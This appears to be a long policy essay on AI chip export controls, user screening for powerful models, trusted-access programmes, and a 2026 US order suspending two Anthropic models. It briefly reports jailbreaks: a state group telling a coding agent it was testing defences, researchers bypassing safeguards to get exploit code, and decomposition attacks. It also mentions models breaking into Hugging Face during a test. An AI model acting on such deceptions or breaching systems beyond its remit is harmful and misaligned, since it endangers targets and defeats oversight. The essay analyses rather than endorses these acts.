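If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company would have had a record of the whole campaign. Individual targets might still have noticed an intruder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But the targets would have had to share what they had found to discover that one group was attacking all of them, and those who noticed nothing would have received no warning. Investigators might never have learned that an AI model carried out most of the campaign, and nobody could have interrupted the campaign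 by closing an account.

Switching models would probably not have been hard, since the group's tools were mostly open-source and the novelty was in how it combined them. In 2025 the switch would have left the group with a considerably less capable model. The loss would be smaller now that Kimi K3 can occasionally complete a simulated break-in by itself. The group could also have rented an open-weight model from a hosting company. The company might have kept logs, though some hosts promise their customers that they don't.

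### Three rules that ask for information

BIS has issued three documents in 2026 that make access to chips depend partly on disclosure. BIS's January rule on the H200 is the most explicit bargain. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To get case-by-case review instead of near-certain refusal, an exporter has to provide, among other things:

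- the number of chips of that type it has shipped to American customers, along with the chip's specifications;
- evidence that sales to China will not delay any American order;
- test results from an independent laboratory in the United States;
- the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and a description of its physical security;
- a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
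- confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. BIS learns from the results how powerful the chips are when they leave the United States. This helps it detect mislabelled chips, but not later resale by the buyer.

Most of what BIS learns about use inside China comes from the buyer through the exporter. The rule allows BIS to check the certifications by any method, but it sets no schedule for visits and requires no regular reports after delivery. BIS could require both as conditions of individual licences. It expected only about 100 extra applications a year, so its staff should have time to read them.

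One licence condition applies to buyers that rent out their chips. Neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this stops a Chinese developer that rents licensed H200s from publishing the models it trains on them, although nearly all leading Chinese developers publish their models. The condition would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a file of weights which chips produced it.

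The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. This makes sense as a way to limit their compute abroad, but it works against visibility, because American officials can visit a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than one in Guizhou.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply those foreign data centres. Exporters had been unsure because the AI diffusion rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, and did not ask them to report those chips. The guidance therefore gave BIS a better view of future sales than of any chips shipped during the year of confusion.

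The third document is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November and put into force three days later. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The new rule mostly works around that position by regulating the chips going into data centres rather than the rental.

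An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. (In export law, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.) That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 A100s, which together have about ten times the threshold TPP.

The licence requirement can also arise later, if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement then applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. Chip exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

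The most valuable part of the rule for visibility may be its 90-day deadline, which gives data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Their applications should give BIS its first systematic picture of which Chinese companies rent large numbers of American chips, and where. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, so BIS gets a record in both cases.

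The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that operate as a linked whole, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below it. The company couldn't easily train one very large model across those sites, but it could run many experiments or serve many users. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people are shown. The same chips can train a language model, and only the data-centre operator could notice if they were used that way.

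How much BIS learns will depend on how it treats the applications. Under the rule, BIS will review them case by case, but the stated aim of the restrictions is to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. If BIS approves some rentals on condition that operators report how customers use the chips, it will get information about Chinese AI development that it never had. But if operators expect refusals, they will drop their Chinese customers without applying. Operators of Asian data centres were already looking for American tenants within weeks, so some seem to expect refusals.

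### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether someone has diverted them. This could be inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose among these methods, and any one would be enough. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law.

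Whether location signals are feasible has been in dispute. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The private claim is credible because Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips.

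The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the House's version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. If the final text keeps the one-year limit, Commerce would have to act by about the end of 2027.

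The Remote Access Security Act has made less progress. It would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology directly, rather than through chip exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it, and it is not among the three chip bills that AIAIAI.FYI lists in the defence bill.

The November rule has made the act less urgent but not redundant. The act could cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, which the rule does not seem to do because it applies to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad. The act would also be harder for a later administration to reverse, and it would give BIS a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

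### Objections to monitoring

Privacy objections are much stronger against some tools than others. A location check reveals that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a server, which few data-centre owners would consider a secret. A list of remote users can reveal a company's clients. Logs of a hosted model can contain medical questions, unpublished research and source code, and a provider has to scan millions of innocent requests to find a few dangerous ones. Providers can limit the harm by having software do the first scan, deleting logs quickly and letting staff read only what the software flags. But monitoring still requires someone to be able to read the flagged conversations.

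A second worry is that a feature for tracking chips could be used to attack them. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none and should never have any. The worry is reasonable for designs that let someone switch a chip off remotely, since a hacker who stole the right keys could shut down a hospital's or an ally's computers. A location check adds some risk, as any new code does, but it only requires the chip to sign a number, so it doesn't create a way to switch the chip off.

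Ansari argues that such features need to leave evidence of tampering, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do, but don't have to be impossible to defeat. This standard is sensible for companies, which can lose their supply of chips if an inspector finds a broken seal, but it works less well against a state that has already decided to do without American chips.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody outside China can verify what happens there. American officials need the Chinese government's consent to inspect a site. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, so a buyer could sincerely promise to keep the army away from its chips and later have to break that promise. BIS can respond to blocked inspections by restricting the companies concerned, as it has threatened to do since 2022, and prosecutors can charge an exporter over false statements. These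 measures punish violations after someone discovers them, but do little to help anyone discover them. BIS should probably assume that it will know how many chips arrived in China but very little about their use.

Monitoring can also drive people to unmonitored systems. The most careful users are likely to leave first, so a provider could keep 99 percent of its customers but lose most of those it needed to monitor. But the 2025 campaign shows that even a state-sponsored group will use a monitored American model when it is better or more convenient. The argument for monitoring therefore depends on hosted models staying clearly ahead of open-weight ones.

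### Measuring what an authority can see

An authority could begin by publishing the share of exported chips that it can account for:

share accounted for = compute confirmed at an approved site in the past 90 days ÷ all compute exported under the rules

Inspectors found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, or 63 percent. The remaining chips may not all have gone to China, but an authority shouldn't treat them as accounted for just because nobody has proved they were smuggled. Counting compute rather than chips stops an operator from hiding the loss of a few powerful servers behind many old ones.

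It could also report how long it takes to detect a diversion. In the Supermicro case, servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors brought charges ten or eleven months later, in March 2026. That is an upper limit on the detection time, because investigators probably knew sooner. If chips responded to a daily location check and a week of missed checks triggered an inquiry, the authority could get its first warning in about a week, though it would still need time to rule out that the chips were being repaired or stored.

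Detection times leave out every diversion that nobody detects, so an agency that caught only clumsy smugglers could report short times. The same problem made the detection rate the weakest part of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

A government can estimate how much evasion its controls miss by staging some itself. Officials could set up front companies, try to rent restricted amounts of compute and count how many cloud firms notice. With the owner's agreement, they could also move a few hundred servers out of a data centre and see how long inspectors take to notice. If 40 front companies applied and 30 opened accounts, the screening would have caught a quarter of them. Real smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than officials, but that figure would at least come from a test rather than from a comparison with tax evasion.

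## Can access be denied to the most dangerous users alone?

Most people who want to use a powerful model mean no harm, so a provider that wants to keep out only the dangerous ones has to tell them apart. It can mistakenly admit a dangerous user or reject a harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people apply to use a model's hacking abilities and 100 of them are dangerous. A check that catches 90 percent of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the rest would stop 90 dangerous people, but it would admit the other 10 and reject about 10,000 harmless applicants.

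harmless users rejected per dangerous user stopped = (999,900 × 0.01) ÷ (100 × 0.9) = 111

The ratio is so high because dangerous applicants are rare. If 10,000 of the million were dangerous, the same check would reject only about one harmless user for each dangerous one it stopped.

Whether the check is worth 111 rejections depends on how much harm one dangerous user could do. Ten fraudsters will probably steal about a tenth as much as a hundred would, so stopping 90 out of 100 prevents most of the harm. But a single person with the right virus could start a pandemic, so stopping 90 may not be nearly enough.

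A provider can admit most of the legitimate users it wrongly rejected by having staff review the rejections. If the reviewers make errors at the same rates as the first check, they will uphold the rejection of 81 dangerous applicants and about 100 harmless ones. Wrongful rejections fall by 99 percent, but the number of dangerous people admitted nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. At $100 per review, this would cost about $1 million.

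Letting people reapply also helps the dangerous ones. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, someone who applies seven times has a 52 percent chance of getting in. A provider can prevent this by keeping a record of rejected passports, unless the applicant has several identities.

### Five ways to tell users apart

Providers and governments can sort people by what list they are on, where they come from, who they are, what they say they want, or what they do. Nobody has measured how well each method works against each kind of user, so the ratings here are rough judgements:

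| Basis for sorting | State agencies | Criminal groups | Lone individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of named entities | Good for known organisations | Poor | Very poor |
| Nationality | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Verified identity and profession | Poor | Fair | Good, except for insiders |
| Stated purpose | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Observed behaviour | Fair | Good | Fair |

A list works against known organisations, such as a military university or a state-owned chip company. It can't include a lone hacker nobody has heard of, and front companies can get round it. Lists also need constant updating. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

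Nationality is easy to define, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous someone is. Suppose 600,000 of the million applicants are foreign, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. Rejecting every foreigner would stop those 80 but let in the other 20. It would also shut out almost 600,000 harmless people, or about 7,500 for each dangerous person stopped.

Checking identity and profession works better against lone individuals, who usually have no suitable job and don't want their real name attached to a crime. Criminals can buy stolen identities, though this costs money and may fail. An intelligence agency can have a qualified security expert apply for access.

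Insiders pass such checks too. Bruce Ivins was an American scientist with the right credentials who worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory. In 2010 the FBI concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

A customer's stated purpose is the weakest basis for denying access, because anyone can make one up. The Chinese state-backed group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 told the model that they were testing defences. Asking about purpose still has some value, since the provider can later compare the answer with what the customer does.

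A provider that judges users by their behaviour doesn't have to rely on what they say about themselves, but it can act only after they have started. That may be soon enough to interrupt a hacking campaign that involves thousands of requests. This approach is much less useful against someone who needs only a few answers about a pathogen.

### A proposal for biology

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes combining checks on the user with checks on the content. In the paper's example, a vaccine researcher and someone trying to modify a virus to evade immunity might both ask which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A filter that checks only the text has to treat both people alike.

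Attackers can exploit this with a decomposition attack, which splits a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones. Under Wybitul's scheme, the model would refuse such borderline questions by default and answer them only for users with the right credentials. Experts would first divide a field into categories by risk. In the biological example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already divides a dangerous field in a similar way, by listing the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

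A provider could enforce these categories in three ways. It could train a separate model for each level of access, which is secure but might require dozens of models. It could filter the answers, as providers already do, but a small, fast filter may miss things that the larger model can interpret. Or it could confine the sensitive knowledge to a module that switches on only when a question needs it. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. This third design is still entirely theoretical.

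The burden on ordinary users looks small. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. But nearly all the affected queries would come from people who work on pathogens, so that percentage doesn't measure the burden on them. A virologist with a recognised certificate would have to show it once, but one in a country that issues no such certificate could lose access altogether, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases.

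The scheme gives legitimate users a way to get answers to questions that models already refuse, but anyone who can't or won't verify loses access to answers that models now give freely. The paper's confident title covers both kinds of question, but its case is much stronger for the questions that models already refuse.

### What trusted-access programmes require

Anthropic and OpenAI already run trusted-access programmes for cyber work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules, updated in October 2026, set out three levels. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

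| Level | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes |
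| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |

The checks get stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous. An individual applying for Defense access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference, contract or redacted test report. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

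An intelligence agency could probably meet those conditions by setting up a front company, waiting a year, hiring two real testers and doing some real work. Those steps would be a serious obstacle for a criminal in a hurry but not for a state.

Both companies also protect accounts after approval, since a thief who takes over a trusted account avoids every check its owner had to pass. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires Red Team firms to run background checks and use devices they control. Anthropic also keeps data from most users of the programme to look for misuse, and it bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

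The programmes also wrongly shut out legitimate users. OpenAI admits that it removed some individual members' access because of a technical problem in its verification process, and they had to reapply. Its support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. One user passed the identity check but failed verification, then learned that the programme allowed no retries or appeals, according to *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, and Anthropic lets anyone reapply after seven days. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, even to well-qualified applicants.

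Neither company appears to have published how many legitimate applicants it rejects or how many approved users it later catches misusing a model, so outsiders can't fill in the numbers in the sorting example. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much misuse the checks prevent.

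A provider can avoid some of the sorting of users by giving customers a finished result instead of the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it to write an attack. This lets in many more defenders. The customer's identity still matters, because someone could submit another organisation's open-source software to find its flaws.

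### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

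After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. The letter's central demand, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". US export rules define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered foreign students in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

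The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that Fable could help operate a cyber weapon, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, using export controls only after the company refused.

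Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor flaws, all already known. In later tests, every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable did not deny anyone that particular ability.

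Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so its account needs some corroboration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Yet when members of Congress asked BIS head Jeffrey Kessler who had assessed the risk, he named CAISI. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the government doesn't appear to have published an assessment that would resolve the question.

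Some critics suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had already put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Whatever the motive, an order that covers only one company's models does little to stop a foreign agency that can open an account with another company offering comparable ones.

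Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked, among other things, whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. For the next four days, nobody could use Fable, while more than 100 organisations could use Mythos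 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards.

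### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export rules cover "technology" as well as goods. As Rozenshtein explains, when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in Chicago, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Handing someone a model's weights would probably count as a release, but users of a hosted model never see its weights.

BIS's long-standing position on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had relied on this position and that the opinions stating it were still on the bureau's website. The law firm adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power.

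Commerce could answer in two ways. First, it could argue that access amounts to release because users can distill a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak and compares it with the treatment of ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States don't cover that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model a controlled release.

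The second argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that an answer itself could count as technology if someone needs the information in it to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyber attacks. This argument would support a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on all use of the model. The letter also did not specify which controlled items Commerce had in mind.

Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence agencies in a specific set of countries, which doesn't seem to cover a Canadian accountant. The other legal basis was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert cited by Dawn said Commerce had never used it before. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process attached to that power. Kessler later said that other departments don't necessarily review such private letters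 the way they review licences.

The critics have the better argument on the rules as written, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. BIS's November rule on remote access doesn't answer the question either, because it concerns chips, not hosted models.

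### The reaction among allies

European governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) said the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) called it a significant step towards normalising such cut-offs. According to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026), politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, amplified calls for European control over AI. Several governments already had plans to support their own models.

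Not every European saw the order as a threat to allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that it may have reflected a real security concern, even if the response was misguided, and that it should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, but a French hospital that lost access to a model overnight would have the same problem whatever Washington intended. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

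The organisations approved in the partial reopening were American, which showed allies that they did not have equal access. Semafor also reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, that was too closely linked to China. Anthropic still reviews applications for its highest level of trusted access together with the US government. A British firm might therefore need Washington's approval for that access, even to test British power grids.

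*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that some users should get more access than others. It asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. The American executive order of 2 June lets the government see models early on the basis of a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a public law.

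### What a nationality rule missed

Nationality was a poor stand-in for risk in this case. Mythos was already limited to a short list of selected users, and the order overrode that selection with a cruder test. The exemption of 26 June in effect dropped that test for approved organisations by letting in their foreign employees. An engineer from India at an approved bank could then use Mythos because the government trusted the bank.

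The order also shut out people who could have reduced the danger. Foreign nationals at Anthropic temporarily lost the right to use the models whose safeguards the company had to repair, and security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. An American criminal would have passed the nationality test if Anthropic had been able to apply it.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality in advance. Checking 200 million users at $2 each would cost $400 million, and it would create a huge store of identity documents for thieves to target. Providers would also need documents that show citizenship. Anthropic's security programme accepts a driver's licence, which in most cases doesn't.

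Preparing for narrower cut-offs would be cheaper and more useful. A provider could set up a way to disable one ability, such as finding software flaws, for everyone except verified security teams. Fable already passes blocked requests to an older model, so most customers would barely notice. If Anthropic had been able to do this on 12 June, and the government had accepted it, programmers, students and hospitals could have kept using Fable for everything else.

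Such preparation makes companies responsible for deciding who counts as trustworthy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that they have commercial reasons to decide differently than the public would want. For example, a company may be slow to reject a large customer. But a government that wants to make these decisions itself would need to know far more about ordinary users than most people would accept.

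### The case for stopping everyone

Sometimes a government can't wait for a company to work out which of its users are dangerous. If someone discovers a way to use a public model to attack power grids, officials may not know for days who is using the method. Cutting off everyone blocks harmless users too, but it leaves no dangerous user with access. A provider can do this within hours if it hosts the model, but nobody can do it to an open-weight model.

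Sorting users also doesn't help when the danger comes from the model itself. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) bases its case for an emergency stop on incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. That incident involved no malicious customer who could have been screened out.

Ted Lieu was also one of the four House members who questioned the June order. He can consistently want the government to have a power and object to how officials used it. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts, but that this order had not met that standard.

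A simple rule shows when a general stop makes sense:

p × H > C

A shutdown is worthwhile if pH > C, where p is the chance that the danger is as serious as officials fear, H is the extra harm per day if it is, and C is the daily cost of the shutdown. In an invented example, a shutdown costs users $20 million a day and a serious flaw would let attackers do $400 million of damage a day. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious flaw is above 5 percent. A government can therefore be right to act on a report that later turns out to be wrong.

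But H includes only harm that attackers couldn't do with another model. If a dozen other models have the same ability, H is close to zero and the stop achieves almost nothing. The estimate of p should also change as testers learn more. An order that was reasonable on Friday may not be by Tuesday, once several teams have tried to reproduce the flaw.

In June the government had no deadline for reconsidering. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. A law could let officials stop a model immediately but make the order expire after a week unless they showed an independent reviewer what the model could do that other models couldn't. The government could still act quickly in an emergency, and the provider would have that week to separate the users it can trust from the rest.

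## Do controls speed up the efforts they are meant to slow?

Critics argue that chip controls backfire by pushing China to build its own industry. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy Huawei's. If the United States blocks the sale, Huawei gains a customer, money to develop its next chip, and feedback on its last one. According to the critics, China will therefore sooner stop needing the chips that the United States can withhold.

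The argument has four steps, and each needs different evidence:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The control sends orders to domestic suppliers | Sales that foreign firms would otherwise have made |
| The orders raise investment and learning | Research that grows faster than at similar firms without restrictions |
| The investment produces competitive goods | Working chips and tools in large numbers |
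| Dependence ends sooner | An earlier date than the country would have reached without the control |

Researchers have mostly studied investment, because companies report their spending and patent offices publish applications. But a control can raise research spending without ending dependence on the restricted products any sooner, for example if firms take years to reinvent what they used to buy.

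### Where the lost orders go

Long (2025) modelled what would happen if American chip firms lost the whole Chinese market at once, in *Decoupling Risks*, a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls on chips. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion of that, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. Mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion, or 12 percent of the American loss. The report acknowledges that actual controls are much narrower than this.

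The Chinese share is probably larger for AI chips, because no Korean or European company sells a close rival to Nvidia's. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Chinese suppliers did not get all of that business, since smugglers and foreign data centres still provided Nvidia chips.

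Extra orders also do little to raise output at a supplier that can already sell everything it makes. Huawei's output depends on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, so another thousand customers would not enable it to make more chips this year. The added demand could still encourage Chinese memory makers to expand. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that these companies already make an older generation of the memory and planned to ship a newer one by 2026.

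### Do restricted firms do more research?

The best evidence that controls speed up the efforts they are meant to slow comes from a 2007 US rule, issued long before the AI chip controls. It restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The government first proposed to restrict 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this change as a natural experiment, comparing Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

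The restricted firms' imports of these products from the United States fell by 90 percent, and their total imports of them fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not replace the lost American goods. The firms' research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese companies that supplied them with the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. That increase probably started from a low base, because the share of suppliers applying for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

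One weakness is that the government chose which products to drop from the list partly by how useful they were to the Chinese military, so the products that stayed may have been ones Beijing wanted to develop anyway. However, most of the extra research came from firms that the Chinese state did not own, which makes a push from Beijing a less likely explanation.

Studies of the Entity List, the US list of named organisations that need special licences, have less consistent results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. After listing, the firms filed fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Chinese firms in fields that supply the listed firms' technologies filed slightly more patents, while those in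 fields that use the technologies filed fewer.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing a firm cut its revenue by 58 percent and its workforce by 33 percent but, on average, did not put it out of business. The true damage may be smaller, because a listed firm can move business to a new company that the data would miss. Albertson and colleagues also cite four papers that found more innovation at listed firms.

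Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure innovation. One measure in those papers is research intensity, which is research spending divided by revenue. If a firm's revenue fell by 58 percent and its research spending stayed the same, its research intensity would more than double.

Research spending can also rise faster than research output. *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields* (Chen) describes a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020. It found that sanctions raised research investment by 52.9 percent but also made innovation much more expensive. If each result cost 30 percent more (an invented figure), 52.9 percent more spending would produce only about 18 percent more results.

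The studies agree most closely that controls tend to hurt the firms they target and help the Chinese companies that could replace the lost imports. This finding supports the first half of the backfire argument. But patents and budgets don't show whether the replacements work, and a chip factory is much harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

China's chip industry spends heavily on research. According to TrendForce, 228 listed companies spent 68 billion yuan, or about $9.5 billion, in the first nine months of 2025. Nvidia alone had operating expenses of $9.2 billion in three months of 2026. Engineers cost less in China, but the comparison suggests that its chip industry still has a lot of catching up to do.

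### Was Beijing already trying?

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Asia Society dates the drive to 2014, when the government set up its first national chip fund. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, which argues that the controls have sped China up, gives the size of each fund:

| Year | Size of national chip fund |
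|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The fund grew by 47 percent between the first two rounds. If it had grown at that rate again, the 2024 round would have been about 300 billion yuan. The actual round was 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) larger. Two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation suggests that most of the 2024 money would have come even without the controls.

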